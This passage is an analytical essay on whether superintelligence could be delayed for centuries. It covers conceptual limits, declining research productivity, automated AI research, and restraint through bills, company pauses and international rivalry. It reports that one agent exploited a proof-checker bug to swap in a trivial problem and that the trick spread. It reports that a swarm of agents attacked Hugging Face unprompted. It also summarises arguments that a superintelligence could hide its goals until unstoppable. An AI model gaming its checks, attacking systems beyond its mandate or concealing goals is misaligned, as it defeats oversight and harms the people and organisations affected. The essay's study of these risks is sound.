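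They illustrate it with a thought experiment. Suppose someone trained a modern AI model on as much text as today's models receive, but the text contained only the science known before Isaac Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, today's models may be improving rapidly by mastering what people already understand, and their progress could slow sharply when they reach the limits of that knowledge.

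The thought experiment compares models with people unfairly. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, so the step took 228 years and the work of thousands of people with telescopes and laboratories. No individual from 1680 could have done it just by thinking, so a model's failure to do it would not show that the model is less capable than an individual human.

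Lerchner's theoretical argument is also about a different subject. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation can't produce consciousness, because a chip contains only continuously varying voltages, which count as symbols only because a conscious being has decided what they stand for. But he distinguishes simulating a mind's behaviour from having its experiences, and his argument denies machines only the experiences. A machine that can simulate behaviour might simulate that of a scientist who invents a concept. His theory implies a limit on ability only if forming new concepts requires experience, which is the point in dispute.

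Chess provides some evidence against this addition. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players didn't have. As *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recounts, they found some and taught them to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero had learned chess only by playing against itself, so it must have formed these concepts itself. People supplied the rules of the game, and a new chess concept is a long way from a new theory of matter. Still, the concepts suggest that the barrier comes from learning only from human writing, and that machines could get past it through trial and error.

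Outside games, trial and error takes time. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI might propose a new physical law in seconds, but would then have to test it at the speed of chemical reactions and heavy machinery. In that case intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science does.

They also think that large, fast collectives of AI systems might reach superintelligence even if the barrier holds each system near the human level. Whether they are right depends on what the barrier prevents. If each system can form new concepts about as well as a person can, many fast copies could form them much faster than humanity does. If the systems can't form new concepts at all, adding copies won't change that. The collective could become superintelligent only if nearly all intellectual tasks can be done with existing concepts, or if people kept supplying new ones.

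Large groups of people don't always combine their intelligence well, either. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from strong players. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech, which needn't limit AI systems. Genewein and colleagues agree that machines could exchange far more information than people can, but consider it an open question how much a group gains when its members are nearly identical.

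### Models that know only the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that developers could attempt a version of this experiment by training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. According to ABVX's *Talkie*, the team refers to Hassabis's question, but their model can't be used to answer it because its training data includes text from after Einstein's discovery. A comparable test for this model would involve later inventions, such as the computer.

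A smaller model, GPT-1900, comes closer. Its developer trained it on 22 billion tokens meant to come from before 1900, then presented it with experimental results that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay and the way light knocks electrons out of metal, and rewarded it for reasoning about what had gone wrong. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer's description of one version, reports a score of 0.58 on a physics test and says a later version did better. But the developer chose which results to present, and noticing which anomalies matter is a large part of making a discovery. The model may also have learned about later discoveries from its training data, since *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a more carefully filtered version, says the data for the standard 22-billion-token base model included some later text.

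Keeping later knowledge out of historical models is hard enough to be a research problem of its own. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several of these models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model that knows nothing after its cutoff date should assign lower probability to descriptions of later events, and the historical models do, with the probability starting to fall around the cutoff. The makers of Talkie avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because such tools can insert present-day facts into old documents, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains.

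Telling a current model to forget what it has learned doesn't work. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers asked three leading models to reason within Aristotle's physics. The models passed only 6 of 15 trials (four by GPT, two by Claude and none by Gemini), and in the trials they failed, they kept bringing back Newton's ideas. This result shows how firmly models retain what they have learned, not whether they could have come up with it themselves.

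Nobody can run the original thought experiment as stated, because far too little writing survives from before Newton to train a modern model. If one of these small historical models failed, that would be weak evidence for the barrier, since the model might only have had too little training data. A clear success would be much stronger evidence against the barrier.

### Which arguments would survive human-level AI

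Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about human-level AI, and it rules out superintelligence only because it rules out that earlier step. If it is sound, the delay is permanent. But a machine as capable as an ordinary person would refute it. Such a machine would also cast doubt on the strict version of the abstraction barrier, at least if it could do original science, because people do form new concepts.

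Kelly, Hoel and Chollet could accept human-level AI without giving up their main claims, and Hoel already expects it. Kelly and Hoel can be right about superintelligence for the next two centuries only if people already perform close to the best possible level across a large share of intellectual work, and if joining specialised systems together cannot get around the trade-offs. Neither writer gives a measurement showing that people are so close to the limit.

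Chollet's argument implies a delay of centuries only if a mind's surroundings improve very slowly. If culture and tools determine what a mind can do, then better culture and tools should raise the limit, and both have changed enormously since 1826. The milder version of the abstraction barrier, in which machines form new concepts no faster than experiments allow, has the same problem. It could add decades to a forecast. But people went from Newton to Einstein in little more than two hundred years, so to delay superintelligence by two hundred years, the barrier would have to slow fast machines much more than it slowed people.

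## The case that progress stalls before any ceiling is reached

Progress could also stall well below any ceiling. The evidence for this is better than for most arguments for a ceiling, since economists have measured how research slows down in many fields. But a slowdown would have to be severe and outlast many attempts to end it to delay superintelligence by two hundred years.

### Five doubts about fast growth

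Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He starts by arguing that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Forecasts of this kind have gone badly wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

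This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of an explosion within months, but a delay of centuries requires much more than the absence of an explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. At 3.5% a year, it would take 200 years. If superintelligence is a thousandfold improvement away, anyone who expects it to take longer than two centuries must believe growth will average less than 3.5% a year, and that claim needs evidence too.

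Two more of his reasons are bottlenecks and physical constraints. If nine-tenths of the work in a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Better AI depends on mining materials, building factories and generating power, and it is hard to believe that all of these could become thousands of times faster at once. Self-improvement would also run into shortages of energy and capital, and eventually into the laws of physics, as chipmaking already has.

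Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Whether growth counts as linear depends on the scale, though. Ord points out that chess Elo ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. The same record can therefore look like diminishing returns on one scale and runaway growth on another. Even linear growth can reach any finite threshold given time, and it took chess programs past the world champion.

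### Ideas get harder to find

The remaining reason, that good ideas become harder to find, has the most evidence. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the research effort in several fields with the progress it produced. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

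The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that research effort in the semiconductor industry rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. So each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to that growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, a fall of 6.8% a year. Even on their most conservative count of research spending, productivity fell eightfold. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

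Medicine and farming show the same pattern. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad, who gives these examples, thinks artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the easiest discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

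A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady exponential growth is an odd standard for judging research. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, to some 32 million times its starting level, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more researchers than the first. The objection is fair, and it also makes Moore's law a poor example of a stall. Chips became millions of times better even as chip research became 18 times harder, and the industry kept funding that research for more than forty years.

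Toby Walsh also included diminishing returns among his six reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He noted that an AI system whose gains halve each time would never more than double its intelligence. He also cited the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that as scientists learn more about something as complicated as the mind, they need ever more specialised knowledge to make further progress.

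Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. For example, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceed any total. But they need 12,367 steps to add up to ten times the first gain, which is more than a thousand years at one step a month. This reply therefore answers the claim of a permanent limit, but not the claim of a delay of centuries. His more useful reply here is that a system that has improved may also find better improvements, in which case the gains need not shrink at all.

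Walsh didn't expect a long delay himself. In 2016 he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, though he thought people might have to program much of it painfully by hand.

### How hard would ideas have to get?

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the study of Moore's law, introduced an equation in 1995 that makes this question precise. Ord describes how researchers have since applied it to AI. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as people find ways to reach a fixed level of ability with less computation, and let *L* be research effort. Then

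d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β).

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size produces the same percentage growth every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

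Now suppose research effort stops growing while efficiency is rising at a rate *g*. After *t* years,

*A*/*A*₀ = (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β),

where *A*₀ is the efficiency at the start. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year for the past decade, which makes *g* about 1.1. If ideas got no harder to find, a further thousandfold gain would take a little over six years. It would take about 56 years if β were 0.5, and about 900 years if β were 1. It would take two centuries if β were about 0.74.

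The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on β. The figures for Moore's law imply a β of only about 0.2, since research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density grew by 35%. At that value, the thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would take about 14 years. But the figures for the wider economy imply a much higher β, somewhere between 2.5 and 5, since productivity has grown by perhaps 1 or 2% a year while research productivity has fallen by 5.1%.

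Part of this difference comes from the units, because doubling an economy's productivity is a far greater achievement than doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Chip density seems more comparable to algorithmic efficiency, since both are narrow engineering measures that have grown very fast. Still, someone who expects a stall can reasonably say that nobody knows β for AI well enough to rule out a high value.

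The 900-year figure also depends on research effort staying constant. With β and λ both equal to 1, the thousandfold gain would take about 148 years if effort grew by 2% a year, and about 61 years if it grew by 6.8% a year, as semiconductor research did.

### When AI does the research

People can't expand the human research workforce at such rates for long, but they might not need to if AI systems can do the work. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *C*. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers, so research effort is *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

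d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β).

Each gain in efficiency still makes the next one harder to find, but it also provides more researchers to look for it. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty, and growth speeds up. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, though less than it would with a fixed number of researchers.

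The table gives the number of years needed for a thousandfold gain, starting from a tripling every year.

| β | Research effort frozen | AI does all research, λ = 1 | AI does all research, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 900 | 6.3 | 56 |
| 1.5 | 19,000 | 56 | 900 |

Automation can cut a 900-year delay to six years. With automation, a delay of two centuries is possible only if β exceeds λ by about 0.74 or more, which means that ideas get harder to find very quickly, extra researchers add very little, or some of both.

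These figures are too optimistic about automation in at least one respect, because they leave out every input except researchers and the computers they run on. If a tenth of the work of AI research can't go any faster, AI could make the research at most ten times as fast. In the case with a frozen workforce and a β of 1, a tenfold speedup would still cut 900 years to about 90.

A more basic problem is that *A* measures efficiency, so a thousandfold gain means getting the same ability from a thousandth of the computation. Ord notes that this models growth in labour, not growth in intelligence. He suggests that even unlimited computation might not produce a system better than people in every domain. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and performance may plateau on tasks without such a check. Someone could accept every number in the table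 and still expect progress to stall on those tasks.

Genewein and colleagues think automation could outweigh the rising difficulty of research. The semiconductor industry took over forty years to increase its research effort 18-fold. They estimate that better chips, better algorithms and more investment together multiply the effective computation available for AI by about ten each year. At that rate, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. It could do so within hours by reassigning computers from other jobs. They conclude that the rising difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly, unless progress stops before AI systems become useful research assistants.

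AI systems have already begun to help improve AI. Ord lists some that found better methods for training neural networks, discovered a faster way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve existing ones. One of Walsh's other arguments is therefore out of date. In 2016 Walsh wrote that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech without getting any better at improving deep learning, and that people had made every improvement to the algorithms.

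But a list of examples doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Writing code more quickly saves little time overall if researchers then wait weeks for an experiment to finish. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and that nobody knows when frictions will start to slow it. The evidence counts against a stall that requires research to remain entirely human, but it doesn't yet show which column of the table applies.

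### How long each round takes

Physical experiments take time however fast the researchers think, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on Bostrom's book, points out that infrastructure is slow to build too. A better factory needs better machine tools, which existing factories have to make, and the whole chain could take years or decades to build. The essay uses this to argue against a takeoff within days, but it still treats superhuman AI as quite likely, even if it takes decades or a century.

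Ord includes these waits in his model as the generation time, which is the time one cycle of AI producing better AI takes. In a simple example that the physicist and AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

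Nobody expects growth to reach infinity in a finite time. Ord proves that it could do so only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, in which case even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would be enough. Any minimum generation time, however short, would rule it out, no matter how large the gain per generation. He thinks a minimum is very likely. AI systems can revise the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades.

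An intelligence explosion might then pass through several phases. At first people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually ability approaches some limit and levels off.

A minimum time per generation makes growth less explosive, but it would have to be very long to delay superintelligence by centuries. If each generation doubled ability, ten generations would bring a thousandfold gain, and each would have to last twenty years to fill two centuries. Only the slowest improvement loops, such as replacing chipmaking equipment, take anywhere near that long. Progress would stall only if the faster loops ran out of improvements and further gains depended on the slow ones.

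### Running short of data, money and tests

An industry can also have plenty of researchers and run out of something else. Genewein and colleagues list the main possibilities, with a way round each. (Their list also includes the abstraction barrier and deliberate slowdowns.)

People who expect progress to stall point first to a shortage of data. Models are growing faster than the supply of new human writing, and by one estimate developers will run out within this decade. Models can write their own training text, but when developers train them repeatedly on unfiltered output, performance levels off or gets worse. A better method is to spend extra computation improving each answer and then train the model on the improved version, which is roughly how AlphaZero learned chess. Simulations and AI agents that act in the world can supply more data. People learn language from a tiny fraction of the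 text that a model needs, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible.

Money is a more serious constraint. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it nearly ten thousand times, which no economy could afford, so this growth has to slow. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI may earn enough to pay for some further growth, and that better chips and algorithms reduce the need for more investment. They estimate that even without more investment, those improvements would cut the computing cost of a fixed task by at least three-quarters every year for as long as the trends lasted.

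Technologies sometimes stall for economic reasons, and can do so for a long time. Airliners cruise no faster today than they did in the 1960s, although engineers know how to build faster ones, because passengers won't pay enough for the extra speed. AI could stall too if more capable machines cost more than they earned. But the stall would last two centuries only if nobody with enough money decided in that time that a more capable machine was worth having, even as its cost fell.

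Progress could also stall because large neural networks, trained first on huge collections of text, are the wrong kind of machine. They still struggle to keep learning after training, and scaling may never fix that. Genewein and colleagues answer that developers have already added much to the original method, including trial-and-error practice and the use of outside tools. If additions aren't enough, researchers can look for a replacement, with help from AI systems below human level. History gives some support to this reply. AI research went through slumps in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, after earlier methods disappointed their backers, and neither slump lasted much more than a decade.

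Evaluation is the obstacle with the least convincing answer. To improve itself, a system must be able to tell whether a change has made it better. Existing tests get too easy within a few years, and people can't reliably grade work they don't understand. A system under pressure to score well may also learn to exploit the test. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread through the group. Some other agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

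AI can help to write new tests and check the work of other AI systems, but Genewein and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to measure general intelligence far above the human level. They suggest testing systems on open-ended goals such as scientific progress. People can check whether an engine works, for instance, without being as clever as the machine that designed it. Such tests are slow, so relying on them could add years to each round of improvement, though two centuries would still leave time for many rounds.

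### What a stall of centuries must assume

A stall lasting two hundred years would require several conditions to hold together. Research resources would have to stop growing, or nearly stop. Ideas would have to get harder to find much faster than they did in the semiconductor industry. People would have to keep doing most of the research, unless extra artificial researchers added very little. And nobody could discover a new paradigm, since that would bring a fresh supply of easy ideas.

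The rate at which ideas get harder to find is a property of the field that people can't change, but the other three conditions could fail in any year. For the stall to have an even chance of lasting two centuries, their combined annual failure rate can't exceed about 0.35%. If the three were independent and equally fragile, each could have only about a 0.12% chance of failing each year, or roughly one in 870. That is a very low chance for something like a funding drought ending or a new idea appearing.

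The conditions would reinforce each other. If AI stopped improving, investors would leave, fewer people would look for a new paradigm, and the existing systems would remain too weak to take over the search. This makes a long stall more plausible than the simple calculation suggests, but only if it begins before AI can do most of the work of AI research. After that point, a laboratory that lost most of its staff could continue its research with the computers it already had.

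## The case for deliberate restraint

Once AI systems can do most AI research, a shortage of researchers or ideas is unlikely to hold progress back for two centuries. Preventing superintelligence would then require persuading people not to build it, and later generations would have to keep agreeing. Chalmers thought such a choice was the most likely thing to stop it. The idea is older than the computer, and since 2025 it has inspired a large public campaign and bills in two legislatures.

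### From Erewhon to relinquishment

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that gave up advanced machinery about four hundred years before the narrator arrives. A professor there had argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals and would eventually supplant people, so it was safer to stop them early. After a civil war that killed half the population, the winners destroyed every machine less than 271 years old and outlawed new ones. The ban is still enforced when the narrator arrives, and officials confiscate his pocket watch. The book is satire, but it contains an early picture of technological restraint lasting for centuries.

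In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that people give up the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He called this "relinquishment" and set no date for starting again. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so the harm from one mistake or malicious act could spread without limit. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be powerful enough for robots to match people.

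### Extinction, control and consent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest current case for restraint in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. A superintelligence might therefore have goals that nobody intended, and it could pursue them by taking the energy and materials that people need to live. It would also have a reason to hide those goals until nobody could stop it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they couldn't learn from the first serious failure of a superintelligence because it would kill them.

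Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, puts more weight on the loss of control. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, he argues that the world's security arrangements assume that people control the most dangerous weapons, but that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and even the country that built it could not command it. He sees no technical solution in sight, and cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

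A third complaint is that a few companies are exposing everyone to this danger without their consent. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The demand for consent doesn't depend on any particular estimate of the risk, since someone who thought the chance of disaster was 5% could still object to strangers taking that chance with her life.

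Events in 2026 made the warnings about control more credible. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. The attack is good evidence that training can produce dangerous behaviour the developer didn't intend, but weaker evidence that developers can't learn to prevent it.

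In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that the right choices could make the risks from AI "very small". Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that careful work will be enough for much more powerful ones. Neither view can be tested on a superintelligence yet, because none exists. This uncertainty strengthens the case for restraint in the short run, because a 10% chance of killing eight billion people would be reason enough to wait and learn more.

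The argument from risk gives much less support to a delay of centuries, because the risk would have to stay high while people kept learning. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like the present understanding of AI. Their argument would no longer apply if researchers found a method they could show was safe.

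### How long the proposals would last

The people calling for restraint want very different amounts of it. Amodei asks companies to slow down but says this does not mean halting training or technical progress. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too short (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). His group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years.

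| Proposal | What it would restrict | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period proposed by Amodei | Using a new model to help build better ones | 60 to 90 days after each model, or longer if a regulator decides |
| Amodei's "pacing" | The speed of progress | After perhaps a year or two |
| Slowdown sought by Lifland | Most progress towards dangerous AI | After many years, once people know how to build it safely |
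| Pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | Training the largest models | When a new federal department has its staff and rules |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Ban in the Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and systems that show early signs of it | Only if Congress repeals it |

Only the last two could plausibly last for centuries, and the 2025 statement might not. If safety research went well, both of the statement's conditions could be met within a decade or two. But a determined minority of experts could withhold the broad scientific consensus it requires long after most of their colleagues were satisfied. Lord Hunt, a former British minister who supports the prohibition, describes the coalition's demand in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as one for "the foreseeable future", which is unlikely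 to mean centuries.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejects pacing. He argues that a slower route to superintelligence still ends in superintelligence, so slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. This goes too far, because extra time would help if safety researchers used it to make progress. But he is right that pacing, by design, only postpones superintelligence.

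### The American and British bills

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. According to the sponsors' summary, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The United States would also seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone else from building it.

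The bill combines this permanent ban with a temporary pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies couldn't train or modify these systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to twenty years, and a court could dissolve an offending company.

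Neither version has left committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances improved on 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers, as HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, urged her party to make the pause and the ban its first priority. But the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

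Even if the ban became law, Congress could repeal it by ordinary legislation, as Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting 200 years, or 100 Congresses, each Congress could have no more than about a 0.7% chance of repealing it.

Landes also warns against reading too much into the midterm elections. Voters in many communities voted on roughly 45 data centre ballot measures in total, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Most of the concern was about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and people with those complaints might accept superintelligence if it were built further away.

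The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to push for a worldwide ban. Miotti, whose organisation drafted the bill, calls it the first of its kind in the world. Days later, more than seventy parliamentarians from several parties urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. The bill was still before Parliament when Miotti wrote about it in September, and a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law unless the government makes time for it.

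### The pauses so far

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, for safety and security work. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They also cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common rules.

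On the same day, Anthropic announced its fourteen-day waiting period on AI self-improvement and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than a hundred additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

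The delay to training probably won't postpone dangerous AI by much, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days, though the group suspects that its model slightly understates the effect. A 14-day waiting period kept up throughout the rapid phase of progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but even if the true delays were ten times longer, they would be under a year.

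Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though a major index provider was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

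Anthropic's earlier promise to pause offers a better test of how long such commitments last. In September 2023, the company pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, less than two and a half years later. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The later delays do not restore the original promise. Anthropic may have been right to change a policy that its rivals did not share, but the episode shows how quickly competition can wear down a sincere commitment, even at a company founded out of worry about AI.

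### Lives lost to delay

If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, so at today's rate about 12 billion would die during a two-century delay. The possible loss is too large to ignore, though nobody knows how many of those deaths a superintelligence could prevent.

Bostrom makes this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence removed ageing and disease, and people kept the low death rate of healthy young adults, they might live for about 1,400 years. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone instead. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, then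 building it gives people more expected years of life whenever

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97%.

Few people would accept a 97% chance of dying soon in exchange for a 3% chance of living for fourteen centuries. The formula values the thousandth year of life as much as the coming one, and it leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Bostrom considers both points in his fuller models. Many of these models favour moving quickly towards superintelligence and then pausing briefly just before reaching it, when safety researchers would have the most advanced systems to study.

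His approach also gives an estimate of how long a delay could last and still benefit people alive today. About 0.75% of them die each year, so a year's wait is worthwhile for them as a group only if the chance that superintelligence goes well rises by at least 0.75% of itself. A chance that starts at 80% can grow at that rate for about thirty years before it reaches 100%, and one that starts at 50% can grow for about ninety, though by then nearly everyone alive at the start would be dead. By this measure, a long pause can be sensible, but a two-century delay can't be, because it would leave people alive today no better off than a permanent ban would.

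The answer changes once future people count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued from the enormous number of people who could live if humanity spread beyond Earth. The galaxies will remain usable for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose only a small fraction of what is possible, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that standard, a delay of two centuries is a trivial loss, as long as waiting reduces the risk.

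Campaigners also reply that a ban on superintelligence wouldn't deprive people of useful AI. Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement. He argues in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) that people can build controllable tools that cure diseases and help with science. If he is right, many of the lives that Bostrom counts could be saved without superintelligence. But the harm from a ban would depend on how broad it is. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would stop work on every model above its size limit, including any that researchers wanted to train for medicine.

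### The race with China

Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of rivalry between countries. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped alone for longer than that, it would probably fall behind, so a delay of even a few years would need China's agreement or some way to hold China back.

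Lifland accepts the reasoning but draws a different conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than the American lead will last, so the United States and China have to reach a deal. A pause in American research would gain time and show China that the offer was serious. If China still seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, he thinks the United States should resume its research, as slowly as it could without losing to China.

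Miotti argues that nobody can win a race to build superintelligence. If it escapes all control, the country that builds it dies or loses power along with everyone else, so no government has an interest in building it. He proposes that a coalition of strong countries ban it at home and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence gathering to stop everyone else. His argument is good if governments agree with him about the danger, but much weaker between rivals who think the danger is smaller. Suppose two governments each think superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each would rather take that chance than live under the other's superintelligence. Both might prefer that nobody built it, but each would race if it expected the other to. If they put the chance at 90%, neither would have much reason to start.

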